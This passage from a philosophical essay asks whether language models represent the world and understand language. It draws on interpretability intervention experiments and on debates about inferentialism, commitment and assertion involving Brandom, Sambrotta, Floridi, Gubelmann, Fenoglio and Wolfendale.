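So far this is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the model's activity while it read the same sentence about Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople", although they had to turn the Byzantine features up further.

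If the model had only stored the pair "Dallas" and "Austin", there would have been no intermediate step at which to substitute California. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model went from the city to its state before reaching the capital, and that the step from a state to its capital works for more than one state. This step resembles what Brandom calls a predicate, a pattern such as "the capital of *x* is …" in which we can replace one term and keep the rest. It also partly meets Evans's Generality Constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to reuse the parts of her thoughts.

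The researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route. They say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A model's inferences may also depend more on their subject than this example suggests. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge of the subject can override it when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, leading to mistakes similar to those people make.

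### What would make the Texas state wrong?

We know what usually activates the California features and what they do to the output, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model wrongly represented Dallas as being in California after the researchers put those features in. The disjunction problem arises here too, with the researchers' intervention in place of the fox. We could just as well say that the features mean "California, or an intervention by researchers", in which case the representation was correct.

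Millière and Buckner accept that passing both tests doesn't provide a standard of correctness. Without one, we can't distinguish a representation from a state that merely comes between a cause and an effect. They think the standard must come from a theory of what the state is supposed to do, usually one that appeals to how training selected that state.

By the standard of pre-training, a state fails if it makes the model predict the wrong word, but a prediction can meet this standard and still be false. If nearly everyone wrote that the capital of Texas was Houston, a model that wrote "Houston" would be predicting correctly. Training on feedback might provide a better standard if the people giving the feedback know the right answers.

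Interventions become more informative once we have chosen a standard. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that is given a sentence with a singular subject and produces a plural verb. If the probe classifies the model's activity as "plural", we can change the activity to "singular" and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, we have evidence that the mistake came from misrepresenting the subject rather than from, say, a fault in how the model chooses verbs.

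Arai and Tsugawa draw a more radical conclusion from the influence of training text, that models have no representational relation to the world. They argue that if we replaced every "Apples are red" in the text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would come to believe that apples are rainbow-coloured. But a child who learned about apples only from a doctored encyclopedia would make the same mistake, and we would say that she had a false belief about apples. So the fact that a model is easy to mislead doesn't show that it fails to represent the world.

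Inferences raise a similar difficulty. The experiment shows that the model goes from Texas to Austin, but it doesn't show that the model ought to do so. For Brandom, a claim gets its content from norms about which inferences one ought to make.

### Inferences without commitments

In Brandom's normative version of inferentialism, someone who says that Dallas is in Texas is answerable for what follows from that claim. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that a model isn't answerable for anything, so it doesn't understand language, however good its inferences look. In his view, models conform to the patterns of people's reasoning without following the rules behind them. Brandom used the same distinction against attempts to reduce norms to regularities in behaviour.

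Sambrotta grants that chatbots offer reasons and take back claims when users challenge them, but he thinks they are only simulating assertion. Adults who correct a child treat her as responsible for what she said, while a program that corrects a model only changes how probable various words are. He proposes calling a model's statements "degenerate speech acts" that have the form of assertions but no speaker who can undertake the commitments an assertion involves.

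Floridi and colleagues agree that language models don't make commitments when they produce text. When Alice writes that snow is white, other people can ask her to justify it. If she gets a model to write "Paris is the capital of France" and relies on the answer, she is still responsible for it. They conclude that a model can't lie. They also say that commitments presuppose consciousness and mental states. This goes beyond Brandom, who saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have concepts.

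One of their own examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer false information about refunds for bereaved travellers. A tribunal held the airline liable, so the company, rather than the chatbot, was committed to what the chatbot had written. Sambrotta rejects the idea that models assert things on someone else's behalf, because usually nobody has clearly taken responsibility for what they write. That may be true of most conversations with a chatbot, but in this case the airline was responsible.

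Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also thinks commitment deserves more weight than it gets in the debate about reference. A model may successfully refer to Air Canada and still write something false about it, or change its answer when asked again.

#### Does training bring norms with it?

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, starts from a theory much like Brandom's and reaches a more favourable conclusion. He thinks a word's meaning consists in the norms for using it. People who follow those norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from the patterns. In his example, Bender and Koller's octopus taps a second cable, used by two other islanders who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening long enough, the octopus could give excellent advice about the bear without ever having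 seen a stick.

The example shows that good advice doesn't require contact with sticks, but it is less clear that the octopus is bound by any norms. An anthropologist can work out the dietary rules of a religion she doesn't belong to without being bound by them. Gubelmann mainly concludes that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models, and he leaves open whether they understand meaning.

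Floridi and colleagues attribute to him the stronger claim that training on feedback makes models take part in practices governed by norms. Arai and Tsugawa defend a similar view. They say that when people rate one answer above another, the lower rating is a kind of sanction and so sets a standard for what the model ought to write. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model doesn't understand the rating as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it.

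That is true of the rating, but it is also true of a small child whom adults correct. According to Sellars, the child's early responses may be mere habits, which she later learns to treat as correct or incorrect. The better comparison is how a trained model responds when somebody challenges it in conversation. A model that gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones is responding to the user's displeasure. If a model instead accepted good objections and rejected bad ones, on subjects where its training hadn't supplied the answer, it would be much harder to deny that it was responding to reasons.

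Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any such test could settle the matter. He says that to undertake a commitment is to have a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word for things. He argues that no amount of good behaviour gives a system that position, but leaves open whether future institutions could.

Fenoglio may be right about commitment, but if so, commitment is a poor test of understanding. The sensible seventeen-year-old in Brandom's comparison can't sign for a mortgage, but she may know exactly what would follow if she did. Similarly, if a court gave a model the power to make binding claims without changing its weights, the model would grasp what follows from those claims no better than before. A strict follower of Brandom has to say that the ruling would give the model's words a content they had lacked.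 It seems more natural to say that the ruling would make the model responsible for claims whose consequences it could already work out.

#### Wolfendale's rumours

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position in between, which Belshaw summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. Wolfendale agrees that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world. But he compares what they write to rumours, which we can interpret, question and trace back to their sources even though no single person may have meant to communicate them. He also points out that people gossip and talk carelessly. He thinks we differ from current models because others can ask us for our reasons and change our minds.

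The comparison explains how a model's sentences can have a meaning without a speaker who vouches for them, but in one respect it understates what the models can do. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can't tell you what to do with your savings, or what evidence would show that it was false. A chatbot that writes the same thing can often do both. It may also drop the claim when you show it the bank's accounts, though the change may not last beyond the conversation. Wolfendale could say that chatbots differ from rumours only in degree, but then it is hard to see why they should differ from careless human speakers in more than degree.
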